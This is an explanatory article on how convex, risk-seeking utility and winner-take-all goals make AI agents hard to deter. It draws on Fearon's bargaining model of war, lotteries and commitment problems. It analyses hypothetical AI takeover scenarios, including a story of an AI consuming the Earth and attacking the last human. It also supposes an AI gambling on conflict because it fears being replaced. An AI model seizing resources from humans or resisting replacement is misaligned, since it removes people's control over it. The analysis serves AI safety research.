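# Convex utility and winner-take-all goals as obstacles to deterring AI agents

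## Risk attitudes, deterrence and the bargaining range

An agent has convex utility over resources when it values each additional unit of money, energy or computing power more than the one before. Such an agent is risk-seeking, so it prefers an even chance at a whole prize to half of the prize for certain. An extreme case is an agent with a winner-take-all goal, which gets no value until it holds the entire prize or controls every rival.

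Some researchers hope to keep the peace with artificial intelligence (AI) agents that have unwanted goals by giving them a share of what they want and threatening to take it away if they attack. Convexity matters because both the share and the threat work badly on an agent that would rather gamble. Writers disagree about how badly. Some think no share could satisfy a convex agent, while others would offer it a lottery in place of a fight, or think that threats and fixed shares still work in some cases. Others expect such agents to be rare, or think training can give them a different attitude to risk. The dispute relies on a few ideas from the economics of risk and one model from the political science of war.

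### Utility over resources

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. Under this theory, an agent facing uncertainty should multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total.

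In a conflict over resources, the outcomes are the amounts each side ends up with. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* (Yass, 2024) defines an agent's utility over resources as how good an outcome the agent could bring about with a given quantity of them. An AI that wants only paperclips, and doesn't care about owning steel or electricity, still has a utility over both because it can turn them into paperclips.

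An agent choosing between a sure 50 and a coin flip that pays 100 or nothing has an expected amount of 50 either way, so its decision depends entirely on the shape of its utility curve. A convenient family of curves is U(x) = x^ρ, where x is the fraction of the 100 that the agent ends up with and ρ is the risk exponent. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the exponent, since U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1, but the sure 50 has a utility of 0.5^ρ, which falls as ρ rises.

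| Shape of utility | Risk exponent | Utility of the sure 50 | Choice | Sure amount as good as the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (risk-averse) | 1/2 | 0.71 | the sure 50 | 25 |
| Linear (risk-neutral) | 1 | 0.50 | indifferent | 50 |
| Convex (risk-seeking) | 2 | 0.25 | the flip | 71 |

The last column is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent considers as good as a given gamble. Under this family, a gamble that gives the whole with probability p and nothing otherwise has a certainty equivalent of p^(1/ρ). The agent with exponent 2 would turn down a sure 70 in favour of the flip, and the agent with exponent 10 would turn down a sure 93.

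Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse so that people can afford to make deals with them, points out that differences in utility express only preferences between gambles. If the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility for an agent than the step from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. A convex agent has the opposite preference. These preferences don't determine how hard an agent will work for its next dollar, so a convex agent is not by definition more energetic or single-minded than a concave one.

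The power function also makes an agent's appetite for a bet depend on how much it already has. With an exponent of 1/2 and nothing in the bank, the agent values a coin flip for $100 at $25. With $1,000 in the bank it values the same flip at about $49, which is close to risk-neutral. One concave function avoids this: constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, with the formula

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is wealth and α sets the strength of the aversion. Existing wealth multiplies the exponential term of every option by the same factor, so it drops out of the comparison. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work through the coin flip for $100 with α = 0.01 per dollar. The expected value of e^(−0.01X), where X is the payout, is 0.684, and the certainty equivalent is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The agent takes the flip over a sure $37 and refuses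 it for a sure $39, at any level of wealth. CARA utility also has a ceiling. By the same formula, an even chance of any sum at all, however large, is worth no more than about $69 to this agent.

### Risk-seeking in what, and for what reason

An agent is risk-seeking only with respect to a particular quantity. Forethought's example is an AI that is risk-neutral in paperclips, meaning that it wants the highest expected number. If each unit of resources makes one more paperclip, the AI is risk-neutral in resources too. But if production has increasing returns, so that output grows with the square of resources, the AI's utility over resources is x², and it will prefer a 50% chance of all the resources at stake to a guaranteed half. An AI can also be risk-seeking in paperclips but risk-neutral in resources. This happens if its utility rises with the square of the number of paperclips while output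 grows with the square root of resources, because the two effects cancel.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observes that a state's risk attitude has meaning only relative to some underlying metric, as money is in economics. For deterrence, the relevant metric is resources, because one side can hand them over and the other can seize them. This is why Forethought recommends compensating AIs with real resources rather than with points on a score that the developers control. An AI could be highly risk-averse in points but, because of how it values paperclips, close to risk-neutral in resources, and it would then still have a motive to rebel.

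A taste for gambling can also have different sources. Two people might both refuse a sure 60 for an even chance of 100. One needs 100 for a ticket home and has no use for 60. The other could use the 60 but likes the risk. Standard theory explains both choices by how much each person values the possible outcomes. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, report the complaint that this conflates the desire for outcomes with the attitude to risk itself. One proposed remedy gives the agent a separate risk function alongside its utilities and probabilities. They are unhappy with that remedy too, because it makes attitudes to risk wholly distinct from what people want for its own sake. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that the two can be separated within expected utility theory. On their account, a person's risk attitude depends on both the marginal utility of money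 and an independent attitude to "pure risk".

The two people in the example make identical choices, so an observer cannot tell them apart from a single choice. But if the price of the ticket falls to 60, the traveller stops gambling and the other person continues. Most of the worry about AI agents concerns the traveller's kind of convexity, which arises when having only part of what a goal requires does little to advance it. An agent that simply likes risk would be hard to deter for a different reason, and it is less clear what would change its mind.

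### Deterrence as an inequality

Let the resources in dispute add up to 1. An agent that keeps the peace holds a share s. If it attacks, it wins everything with probability p, and if the attack fails it keeps f, which may be zero. Keeping the peace is at least as good for the agent as attacking when

U(s) ≥ pU(1) + (1 − p)U(f).

The right-hand side is the expected utility of attacking, so the condition holds when the share is at least as large as the attack's certainty equivalent. A defender can help satisfy it by raising s with a better offer, lowering p with better defences, or lowering f by making failure worse for the agent. If attacking also reduces the agent's utility by c, win or lose, the right-hand side falls by c.

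If an agent has an even chance of success and would be left with nothing after failure, it needs half of everything to hold back if it is risk-neutral, a quarter if its risk exponent is 1/2, and 71 per cent if its exponent is 2. Forethought uses the risk-neutral case to show how much an AI can demand in return for holding back, even without convexity. A paperclip-maximising AI that gives itself a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe will hold back only for more than half of the universe's resources. That would be bad in itself, since most of the universe would end up as paperclips. An AI with that much might also soon be able to seize the rest, and it might not believe the promise in the first place. By contrast, the CARA agent described above would settle for a sure $70.

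The same inequality can account for an agent's doubt that the promise will be kept. If the agent expects to receive its share with probability q and otherwise gets nothing, and a failed attempt also leaves it with nothing, the left-hand side becomes qU(s). A risk-neutral agent then needs a share of at least p/q, so at p = 0.5 and q = 0.8 the required share rises from 0.5 to 0.625. The promise must be credible as well as generous, whether the agent's utility is concave or convex, because if q is below p, even an offer of the entire prize is worse for the agent than trying to take it.

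### Fearon's model

The inequality covers only one side. The other side must also prefer the arrangement to a fight, and it may not want to give up as much as the first side demands. Fearon's 1995 article, which is about states, combines the two conditions.

Two sides, A and B, divide a prize of size 1, with A getting x and B getting 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the whole prize. In Fearon's model, fighting also lowers A's utility by c_A and B's by c_B. If both sides are risk-neutral, a share of x is worth x, so A's expected utility from war is p − c_A and B's is 1 − p − c_B. A prefers any x above p − c_A to war, and B prefers any x below p + c_B. The bargaining range is the set of settlements between those two points, which both sides prefer to fighting.

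Fearon illustrates the bargaining range with $100. Two people can split the money however they agree, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them, so any split that gives each person between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War*, a set of mathematics lecture notes, gives a slightly less symmetrical example. The first side wins with probability 0.4, the second wins with probability 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2. War is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the first side and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 to the second. The first side will accept any share of at least 0.2, and the second will concede up to 0.6 because it must keep at least 0.4. Any share for the first side strictly between 0.2 and 0.6 is therefore better than war for both, and at each end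 point one side is indifferent. If they divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning, each gets 0.2 more than it would from war, because it avoids the loss from fighting.

When both sides are risk-neutral, the width of the range is the sum of their costs, 0.4, regardless of who is stronger. If the first side's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range shifts up to between 0.5 and 0.9 but stays the same width. Relative strength therefore determines who gets the better deal, but there is room for a deal only because of the costs.

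The costs in this set-up are measured in utility, so they depend on how much each side cares about the prize as well as on the damage it expects. Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from beating each other would have large costs in this sense even if neither expected much destruction. A cost of 0.2 is a fifth of the difference in a side's utility between holding the whole prize and holding none of it. For a risk-neutral side, this is the same as losing a fifth of the prize, but for a side with a curved utility function it generally is not.

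### Why war is a puzzle, and the assumption behind the puzzle

If a range like this always exists, it is hard to see why anyone fights. Both sides know beforehand that war will destroy something, so both would be better off agreeing at once to whatever the war would have decided. Fearon criticizes much of the earlier literature for overlooking this problem. A common explanation, for instance, is that war happens when each side expects the benefits to exceed the costs, but this doesn't explain why the two sides fail to settle. In the example with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, both sides expect a positive return from war, 0.2 for one and 0.4 for the other, yet both would still prefer many possible settlements.

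Fearon's answer is that something must stop the sides from finding the deal or from trusting it. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to the terms. He also allows that a prize might be impossible to divide, but finds this explanation less convincing. The lecture notes give a numerical example of private information. Both sides are still risk-neutral and have the same chances of winning, but the first side does not know the second side's cost of war and regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The first side's best move is to demand 0.8 of the prize, which leads to war with probability 0.4, even though a settlement that both sides prefer to war is always available.

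All of this depends on there being a deal that both sides prefer to war. Fearon proves that one exists if there is a true probability of victory, the prize is divisible, and neither side is risk-seeking. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting the whole prize has a utility of 1, a risk-neutral side's utility curve is the straight line between those points, and a risk-averse side's concave curve never falls below it. A sure 0.4 of the prize is then worth at least as much to either as a 0.4 chance of all of it. A split in proportion to each side's chance of winning is therefore worth at least as much to each as a war that harmed neither, and since real wars do harm, both prefer the split. Risk aversion usually widens the range of such deals further. A risk-seeking side's convex curve runs below the line, so a sure 0.4 is worth less to it than a 0.4 chance of everything. A deal is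 then no longer guaranteed, although one may still exist if war is harmful enough.

Textbook versions of the model can obscure how much depends on this condition. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War* offer two readings of p, as the probability that a state gains the entire resource or as the proportion of it that the state ends up with, and treat them as mathematically identical. They are identical for a risk-neutral side, but a side with convex utility prefers a probability p of gaining everything to a certain share p, which makes it harder to deter.

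Fearon thought the condition was mild. Loosely, it requires that leaders prefer an even split to an even chance of all or nothing, which he found plausible because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power. He compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler, who will keep accepting bets until the state is gone, and doubted that many leaders had ever been like that, with Hitler as a possible exception. His judgement about heads of state gives little reason to expect the same of an AI agent, whose goals may have nothing to do with keeping what it has. The debate over deterring agents with convex utility starts by dropping this condition.

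## The view that no share can satisfy a convex agent

The pessimistic view of convex agents starts from the price of buying one off. If a failed attack leaves the agent with nothing and fighting has no other cost, that price is the certainty equivalent of attacking. For an agent with utility x^ρ and a chance p of winning the whole prize, it is the share

s = p^(1/ρ).

For a risk-neutral agent, this share equals its chance of winning. A concave agent accepts less than that, and a convex agent demands more.

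| Risk exponent | Share needed if an attack succeeds 1 time in 10 | Share needed if it succeeds 1 time in 100 | Chance above which an agent holding half attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.1% |

With a one-in-ten chance of winning, an agent with an exponent of 1/2 settles for a hundredth of the prize, while an agent with an exponent of 5 holds out for 63 per cent. To avoid a fight with the second agent, a defender who would win nine times out of ten would have to give up most of the prize. The last column applies the same formula in reverse to show when an agent that already holds half of everything attacks. It does so when its chance of success exceeds 0.5^ρ, which is 25 per cent at an exponent of 2 and about 3 per cent at an exponent of 5. An agent with a winner-take-all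 goal values any share short of the whole at zero, so it attacks at any chance above zero, and only the entire prize would deter it.

Better defences reduce the share of the prize needed to satisfy a convex agent, but slowly. A tenth of the prize is enough for a risk-neutral agent if the defender keeps the agent's chance of success at or below 10 per cent. For an agent with a utility exponent of 2, the limit is 1 per cent, and with an exponent of 5 it is 1 in 100,000.

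The formula takes p as given, although an agent's attitude to risk may affect how well it fights. *Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) studies contests in which each side spends money or effort to improve its chances. It finds that when the contestants have limited liability, the more risk-averse one always has the better chance of winning. If this also holds when one contestant is risk-seeking, convex agents' chances of winning will be somewhat lower than those in the table. At high exponents, this would not reduce the required share much. When the exponent is 5, halving the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the share from 0.63 to 0.55.

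*Achieving Generational Peace in Mali through Intergenerational Mean-Field-Type Game-based Incentives* (2026) reports a similar result for human groups, using a model of armed conflict in the Sahel. In the model, a group's chance of winning equals its share of total resources. When resources are unequal enough, groups above a certain level of risk-seeking start conflicts even though their expected return is negative, because they put so much weight on the small chance of a large prize. The paper suggests this could explain why jihadist groups, bandits and coup plotters fight far better-equipped opponents.

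The model shows that risk-seeking would be enough to produce such attacks, but it does not show that these groups are risk-seeking. O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, criticizes political scientists for inferring a taste for risk from a risky choice. Any agent that maximizes expected utility, even a risk-averse one, will take a gamble if the safe alternative is bad enough.

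### Why punishment loses its grip

A defender can also threaten to take away what the agent already has, but a convex agent has little to fear from this because it places little value on partial holdings. An agent that holds half of the prize and has an exponent of 1/2 would lose 0.71 in utility if its attack failed and gain only 0.29 if it succeeded, so the threat is serious. At an exponent of 2, it would lose 0.25 or gain 0.75. At an exponent of 5, it would lose 0.03 or gain 0.97, so the possible gain is 31 times the possible loss.

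Threatening a harsher confiscation adds almost no deterrence. If the agent with an exponent of 5 lost half of its holding, it would keep a quarter of the prize but lose 97 per cent of its utility. Taking the remaining quarter would remove only the other 3 per cent.

Carrying out the milder threat would also make the agent more dangerous. With half of the prize, it needed about a 1 in 32 chance of success to attack, but with a quarter it needs only about 1 in 1,000. Concave agents also become easier to tempt when they are poorer, but the change is much smaller. At an exponent of 1/2, the same loss lowers the required chance from 71 per cent to 50 per cent.

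Human deterrence relies on more than the resources in dispute. States also refrain from attacking each other's cities because their own people could be attacked in return. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems with roughly human-level power and argues that this restraint may be missing from a conflict between humans and AIs. If any AI system can fight, there may be no AI civilians to hold hostage. AIs may also have no cities and no territory comparable to a country's. Humans might then have little to threaten except the AI's share, and convexity weakens that threat.

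### The last townhouse

Mako Yass takes this reasoning to an extreme in a short story in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*. The story's AI has hollowed out the Earth and spread into space, and its utility doubles with every additional unit of resources. Yass suggests that a system that has seized control of its own reward could end up with such a utility function, since each extra bit of memory would let it store a reward twice as large.

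One human is left, in a townhouse that takes up about one part in two trillion of the world. The human has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe, wired to burglar alarms. The AI calculates that its best plan for seizing the house has a one in 80 billion chance of working. It attacks anyway, the alarms detect the attack, and the bomb destroys everything, including the AI.

This was the right choice by the AI's own values. By Yass's count, the memory that would fit in the house would double the AI's utility another 300 billion times, and only 37 doublings are needed to outweigh odds of one in 80 billion. Waiting would not have helped, since the human's defences were improving. Yass concludes that such an agent will accept any risk of ruin for a tiny chance of getting slightly more.

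The share that would satisfy a convex agent depends on its particular utility function. An exponential agent whose utility doubles with each added unit will give up a one-in-ten chance of everything only if it already holds all but about 3.3 units of the prize, whether the prize is a hundred units or a trillion. If the doubling never stops, the share that satisfies the agent approaches the whole as the prize grows.

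The power function x^ρ is far less extreme when an agent already holds nearly the whole prize. An agent with an exponent of 5 and 99 per cent of the prize attacks only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent. To attack the townhouse at odds of one in 80 billion, an agent with power utility would need an exponent of about 50 trillion. So convexity makes an agent hard to satisfy, but it takes something like unbounded exponential utility or a winner-take-all goal to make an agent demand practically everything.

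The story also depends on a threat that can fail. If the bomb were certain to go off, even an exponential agent would gain nothing by attacking and would leave the house alone. But a defence that fails one time in 80 billion wouldn't deter it, and real defences are much less reliable than that. Readers of the story replied that the human could have offered the AI a lottery with better odds than the attack. To satisfy the AI with a fixed share, though, the human would have had to give up nearly the whole house.

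### When both sides are convex

A convex agent's demand for a large share doesn't rule out a settlement if the other side is willing to concede that much. The other side's willingness depends on its own attitude to risk, and a settlement is hardest to reach when both sides are convex.

*Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* extends its example, in which the two sides have chances of winning of 0.4 and 0.6 and costs of 0.2, by giving both sides the utility function x^ρ, applied to each side's own share. War is still worth 0.2 to the first side and 0.4 to the second, but the smallest share each would accept instead of war is now 0.2^(1/ρ) for the first and 0.4^(1/ρ) for the second.

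| Risk exponent of both sides | Least the first side accepts | Most the second side concedes | Width of the bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3/2 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 | none |

At an exponent of 2, the first side wants at least 0.45 and the second wants to keep at least 0.63. These add up to 1.08, more than there is to divide, so they fight even though both know the odds and know that fighting is costly. The range of deals both would accept disappears when the exponent reaches about 1.77. In this example, a mild taste for risk on both sides still leaves room for a deal because the costs of war offset it.

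Higher costs would restore the range, but the costs needed rise quickly with the exponent. At an exponent of 2, raising each side's cost from 0.2 to 0.24 is enough to make one split acceptable, 0.4 for the first side and 0.6 for the second. At an exponent of 5, each side's cost has to be almost 0.4, which leaves the first side with an expected gain from war close to zero.

If war costs nothing and both sides have convex utility, even slightly, no division of the prize is acceptable to both. A convex side's certainty equivalent for a chance p of the whole prize is greater than p if the outcome is uncertain. The two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so the shares they demand must add up to more than 1. With chances of 0.4 and 0.6 and an exponent of only 1.1, they demand 0.43 and 0.63. The argument works for any strictly convex utility function, not just power functions.

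Economists have mostly studied the opposite case, in which rivals are risk-averse. Skaperdas (1991), *Conflict and attitudes toward risk*, is part of a line of work in which risk aversion can make war unattractive even if it destroys nothing, because a guaranteed share is better than a gamble on winning everything. *Economics of Conflict*, a later survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, lists risk aversion among the reasons rivals prefer to settle. Rivals with convex utility prefer the gamble, which gives them a reason to fight, and only the costs of war count against it.

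Convexity can also cause wars while a bargaining range still exists. *Risk preferences, uncertainty, and war* (Tarar 2022) analyses bargaining in which the side making an offer is unsure whether the other will accept it. Making a tougher offer is then a gamble, in addition to the gamble of war. The paper finds that even a small increase in either side's willingness to take risks makes war more likely, including when both sides remain risk-averse. In the example above, an exponent of 3/2 may therefore be more dangerous than the remaining range suggests, because the two sides have less room for error and each is more willing to risk a refusal.

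These results for two sides with convex utility fit a conflict between two AI agents better than one between an AI and humanity. Yass thinks people's utility over resources is mostly concave. When only one side's utility is convex, the destruction a war would cause can still make a deal better for both sides.

An AI that would rather fight than accept its share could cause a war even if it doesn't attack first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which human authorities choose whether to trust an AI or pre-empt it, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. Both sides are rational and know each other's incentives. If the AI does worse by fighting than by cooperating, mutual restraint can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. If the AI does at least as well by fighting, the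 only equilibrium is for the humans to pre-empt and the AI to fight.

Convexity makes the condition for peace harder to meet. Under the buy-off formula, an AI that holds half of the prize and has an exponent of 5 prefers to fight if its chance of winning is above 3 per cent. Humans who knew this would have a reason to strike early, even if the AI was still very likely to lose.

### Fearon's exclusion of risk-seeking leaders

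Fearon set this problem aside because leaders normally want to keep their territory and power, and few have behaved like compulsive gamblers. In applying Fearon's theory to AI, Goldstein doesn't discuss risk-seeking. He assumes that a share's value is proportional to its size, so an AI with an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the prize values war at 0.4. Some bargain is then always better than war for both sides, and Goldstein attributes war to disagreements about who would win and to promises that neither side can trust. If both sides instead had a utility exponent of 2, each would demand at least 57 per cent of the prize, so no division would satisfy both even if they agreed about who would win and trusted each other's promises.

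Fearon's appeal to what leaders want is the part of his argument that applies least well to AI agents. A head of state usually has a lot to lose, including an office, a country and possibly a life, and would gain less from a second country than from the first. This is a reason to expect leaders to have concave utility, but it might not apply to an AI.

Goldstein argues that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power and resources because these help with most goals, a claim sometimes called instrumental convergence. But this claim implies only that an AI's utility rises with its resources, which is true of both convex and concave agents. It gives no reason to think that the AI would be content to protect what it has.

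The claim that risk-seekers are rare is questionable even for human leaders. In *Risky but Rational*, Goemans and Fey (2008) point out that Fearon's argument concerns leaders who are risk-seeking over every possible outcome. They think leaders who are risk-seeking over some outcomes are fairly common.

In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office and needs majority support from some group, such as the military or a ruling party. Each member is more likely to support the leader if the country does well in the conflict. Around the point where the majority is in doubt, a slightly better result greatly improves the leader's chance of staying in office, while far below that point small changes hardly matter. This gives the leader an S-shaped utility function over the outcome of the conflict, convex for bad outcomes and concave for good ones.

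The effect can be large. Suppose the group has 200 members and each supports the leader with a probability equal to the country's share of the prize. Under Goemans and Fey's approximation, a leader who accepts a guaranteed share of 0.4 has about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. An even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average but raises that chance to about 25 per cent. Even a leader with no particular liking for risk has little to lose by gambling when the safe outcome makes removal almost certain.

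Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany at the end of 1916. Its political leaders wanted a peace good enough to keep them in power, and they approved unrestricted submarine warfare even though they thought it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain knew how dangerous the submarines were but still would not offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. An AI that expected its developer to replace it unless it achieved some result would be in a similar position, even if it was otherwise cautious.

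O'Neill also questions whether Fearon's condition has a clear meaning outside territorial disputes. To say that a leader prefers half of something to an even chance of all or nothing, we need to know what half of it is. Many of the goals that states pursue can't be measured the way land can. This is less of a problem for AI agents competing over money or computing power, and more of one if they want control.

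O'Neill proposes a definition of risk-seeking that needs no scale. Suppose a person can choose between two gambles. The first offers an even chance of both a sports car and a speedboat or neither, and the second offers an even chance of just the car or just the boat. Both gambles give the same chance of getting each item, so someone who prefers the first is risk-seeking. An AI that needed both a chip factory and a power station to get any use from either would likewise prefer an even chance of both or neither.

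Another reason compulsive gamblers might be rare among leaders is that they tend to lose everything. This offers limited protection against an AI. A gambler's eventual ruin does little to help an opponent who loses the first bet, and in Yass's story even the AI's failure destroys the opponent.

Competition does not always weed out risk-takers either. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) models populations in which individuals inherit a preference for certain gambles and only the highest scorer in each group reproduces. Suppose that a safe option always scores 1, while a gamble with the same average scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In a group of two, a safe player beats a gambler two times out of three. But a single gambler in a group with nine safe players wins a third of the time, more than three times its proportional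 share of one in ten.

Dekel and Scotchmer prove that when large groups form at random, selection favours gambles with the best chance of a very high score. In small groups it need not favour risk-taking, and the result is weaker when the whole population competes in one contest. A developer that trains many candidate systems and keeps only the top scorer would be running a large-group contest, which could favour gamblers, whereas politics tends to remove them. However, the contest would reward gambling on scores, and a system that does this may still be cautious with resources.

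## The view that a lottery can replace war

A convex agent turns down a safe share because it would rather gamble on getting everything. War is one such gamble, but it is destructive. The main reply to the pessimistic view is that two sides can gamble without fighting, by agreeing on odds and holding a random draw in which the winner takes the whole prize.

In the running example, the first side has a 0.4 chance of winning a war and the second has a 0.6 chance. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, so war is worth 0.2 to the first side and 0.4 to the second. A lottery that the first side wins with probability q is worth q to the first side and 1 − q to the second. The first side prefers the lottery to war if q is above 0.2, and the second side prefers it if q is below 0.6.

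The risk exponent does not affect this calculation. It affects how much an agent values having part of the prize, and a lottery for the whole prize always leaves an agent with all of it or none.

| Utility of both sides | Fixed shares for the first side that both prefer to war | Lottery odds for the first side that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1/2 | 0.04 to 0.84 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Exponent 1 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
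| Exponent 2 | none | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Exponent 10 | none | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Winner-take-all goal | none | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The lottery is meant for sides that no fixed share of the prize can satisfy. Risk-averse sides would do better with a fixed share. If utility is the share of the prize raised to the power 1/2, a guaranteed 40% of the prize gives the first side a utility of 0.63, while a 40% chance of the whole prize gives it an expected utility of only 0.4.

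A lottery can also let a strong defender give up far less, on average, than a fixed share would. An agent with an exponent of 5, a 1 in 100 chance of winning a war and nothing to lose by fighting would demand a fixed share of 40 per cent of the prize, but it would accept a lottery ticket with slightly better odds than 1 in 100. So would an agent with a winner-take-all goal, which would otherwise demand the whole prize.

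### Prizes that nobody can divide

An agent with a winner-take-all goal treats a divisible prize as if it were indivisible, and an agent with strongly convex utility nearly does. Political scientists have long discussed indivisible prizes as a possible cause of war, and much of their analysis applies to these agents.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible. States can compensate each other with money or link one dispute to another. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, and the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, the sides can take turns or choose at random. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

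Some of these methods work better with convex agents than others. Money does not help much if the agent can turn it into the resources it already wants, because the payment is then another partial share. Linking disputes helps if the agent wants all of one thing but not all of everything, because each side can then take a whole prize.

Taking turns can work when an agent's utility adds up over time. With a utility exponent of 2, holding the entire prize for 40 per cent of the time is worth 0.4, while holding 40 per cent of it all the time is worth 0.16. But each side would have to give up the prize when it held everything and was strongest.

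States rarely use such arrangements even when they could. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the candidates alternate. Alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. He concludes that disputes usually look indivisible because of domestic politics or something similar, not because of the issue itself.

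### From indivisibility to commitment

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), goes further and argues that a bargaining range still exists when the prize is indivisible. In his example, two states want a territory that they cannot split. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery with the same probabilities is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, so both states do better with the lottery than with war.

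The argument applies to more than a single battle, because any conflict, however complicated, gives each side some probability of winning the prize and has some expected loss. A lottery with the same probabilities avoids the loss. Powell applies this to risk-seeking states as well, and thanks Fearon for pointing out the extension in private correspondence.

Fearon took a different view in an earlier paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), where he set risk-seeking states aside as an uninteresting case, partly because a taste for risk tends to make war efficient. That holds if the only alternatives to war are fixed divisions of the prize, but if a lottery is also possible, war is wasteful whenever fighting uses up or destroys anything of value.

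Convexity can even make a lottery easier to agree on. The running example measures the damage from war in utility, but in Powell's model war destroys part of the prize, which matters more to a convex agent. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a risk-neutral winner loses a fifth of the value of winning, but a winner with an exponent of 5 loses two thirds of it, since 0.8^5 is about 0.33. Suppose the first side has a 0.4 chance of winning a war and the second has a 0.6 chance. If both are risk-neutral, they both prefer a lottery to war when it gives the first side a chance between 0.32 and 0.52. If both have an exponent of 5, that range widens to between 0.13 and 0.80, even though no fixed share of the prize would satisfy both sides.

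If a lottery that both sides prefer to war always exists, a lack of acceptable deals cannot explain why they fight. Powell concludes that rational states have two basic reasons for war instead of Fearon's three. They may lack information about each other or be unable to commit to an agreement. He compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will both prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if each is about as likely to win either way, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can ignore the result and go to court anyway.

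The information problem affects lotteries much as it affects fixed shares. If the first side believes it would win a war with probability 0.7 and the second believes its own chance is 0.8, they will demand lottery odds of at least 0.5 and 0.6, respectively. Those add up to more than 1, so no lottery satisfies both.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes how artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better, might solve this information problem. Suppose an agent cannot prove how strong it is without also revealing a secret about its weapons. It could reveal both on condition that its rival commits not to exploit the secret. The two could then hold a lottery that matches each side's true chance of winning, without the damage of war. This solution also relies on commitment.

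### The same proposal for AI agents

Readers of *All About Concave and Convex Agents* had the same idea without referring to Powell. One suggested that two agents with exponential utility could flip a coin weighted by their relative power, and the loser would hand over all its resources.

Another reply is for the human in the townhouse story to offer the AI better odds than an attack would. If the AI believes it has a 1 in 8 billion chance of stealing the house, the human proposes a random draw that gives it a 1 in 7 billion chance of getting the house. If the AI loses the draw, it shuts down and returns the Earth. The AI improves its chances by about 14 per cent, and the human, who had only a townhouse left, almost certainly gets the Earth back.

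A third reply is that an agent willing to risk everything for slightly more matter also has a strong reason to avoid a war that would destroy even a little of it. Such an agent would rather take a 1 in 10^50 chance that people stand aside and leave it the universe than fight them and lose a kilogram. This is correct if the kilogram would have doubled the agent's utility at least 167 times, because 2^167 is greater than 10^50.

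The discussion also includes the objection that the losing side has no reason to keep its word once the coin lands. The only exception mentioned is an agent that follows timeless decision theory. For such an agent, it can be rational to keep a costly promise because the other side made the deal only after predicting that the agent would keep it. This reasoning holds only if the other side can predict the agent reliably.

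### After the draw

Before the draw, each side prefers the lottery to war. After it, the loser must choose between getting nothing and going to war. In the running example, a loser that accepts the result gets 0, while fighting gives an expected 0.2 to the first side or 0.4 to the second. Either side would therefore fight if it lost, so the lottery only delays the war.

A side that plans to cheat also has a reason to agree to the lottery. Suppose the odds are 0.4 and 0.6 and the second side would honour a defeat. The first side wins everything with probability 0.4 and otherwise goes to war, which is worth 0.2 to it. The agreement is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 to the first side, compared with 0.4 if it honoured the result. The same plan would raise the second side's payoff from 0.6 to 0.76. Even eager agreement to a lottery is therefore weak evidence that a side will abide by the result.

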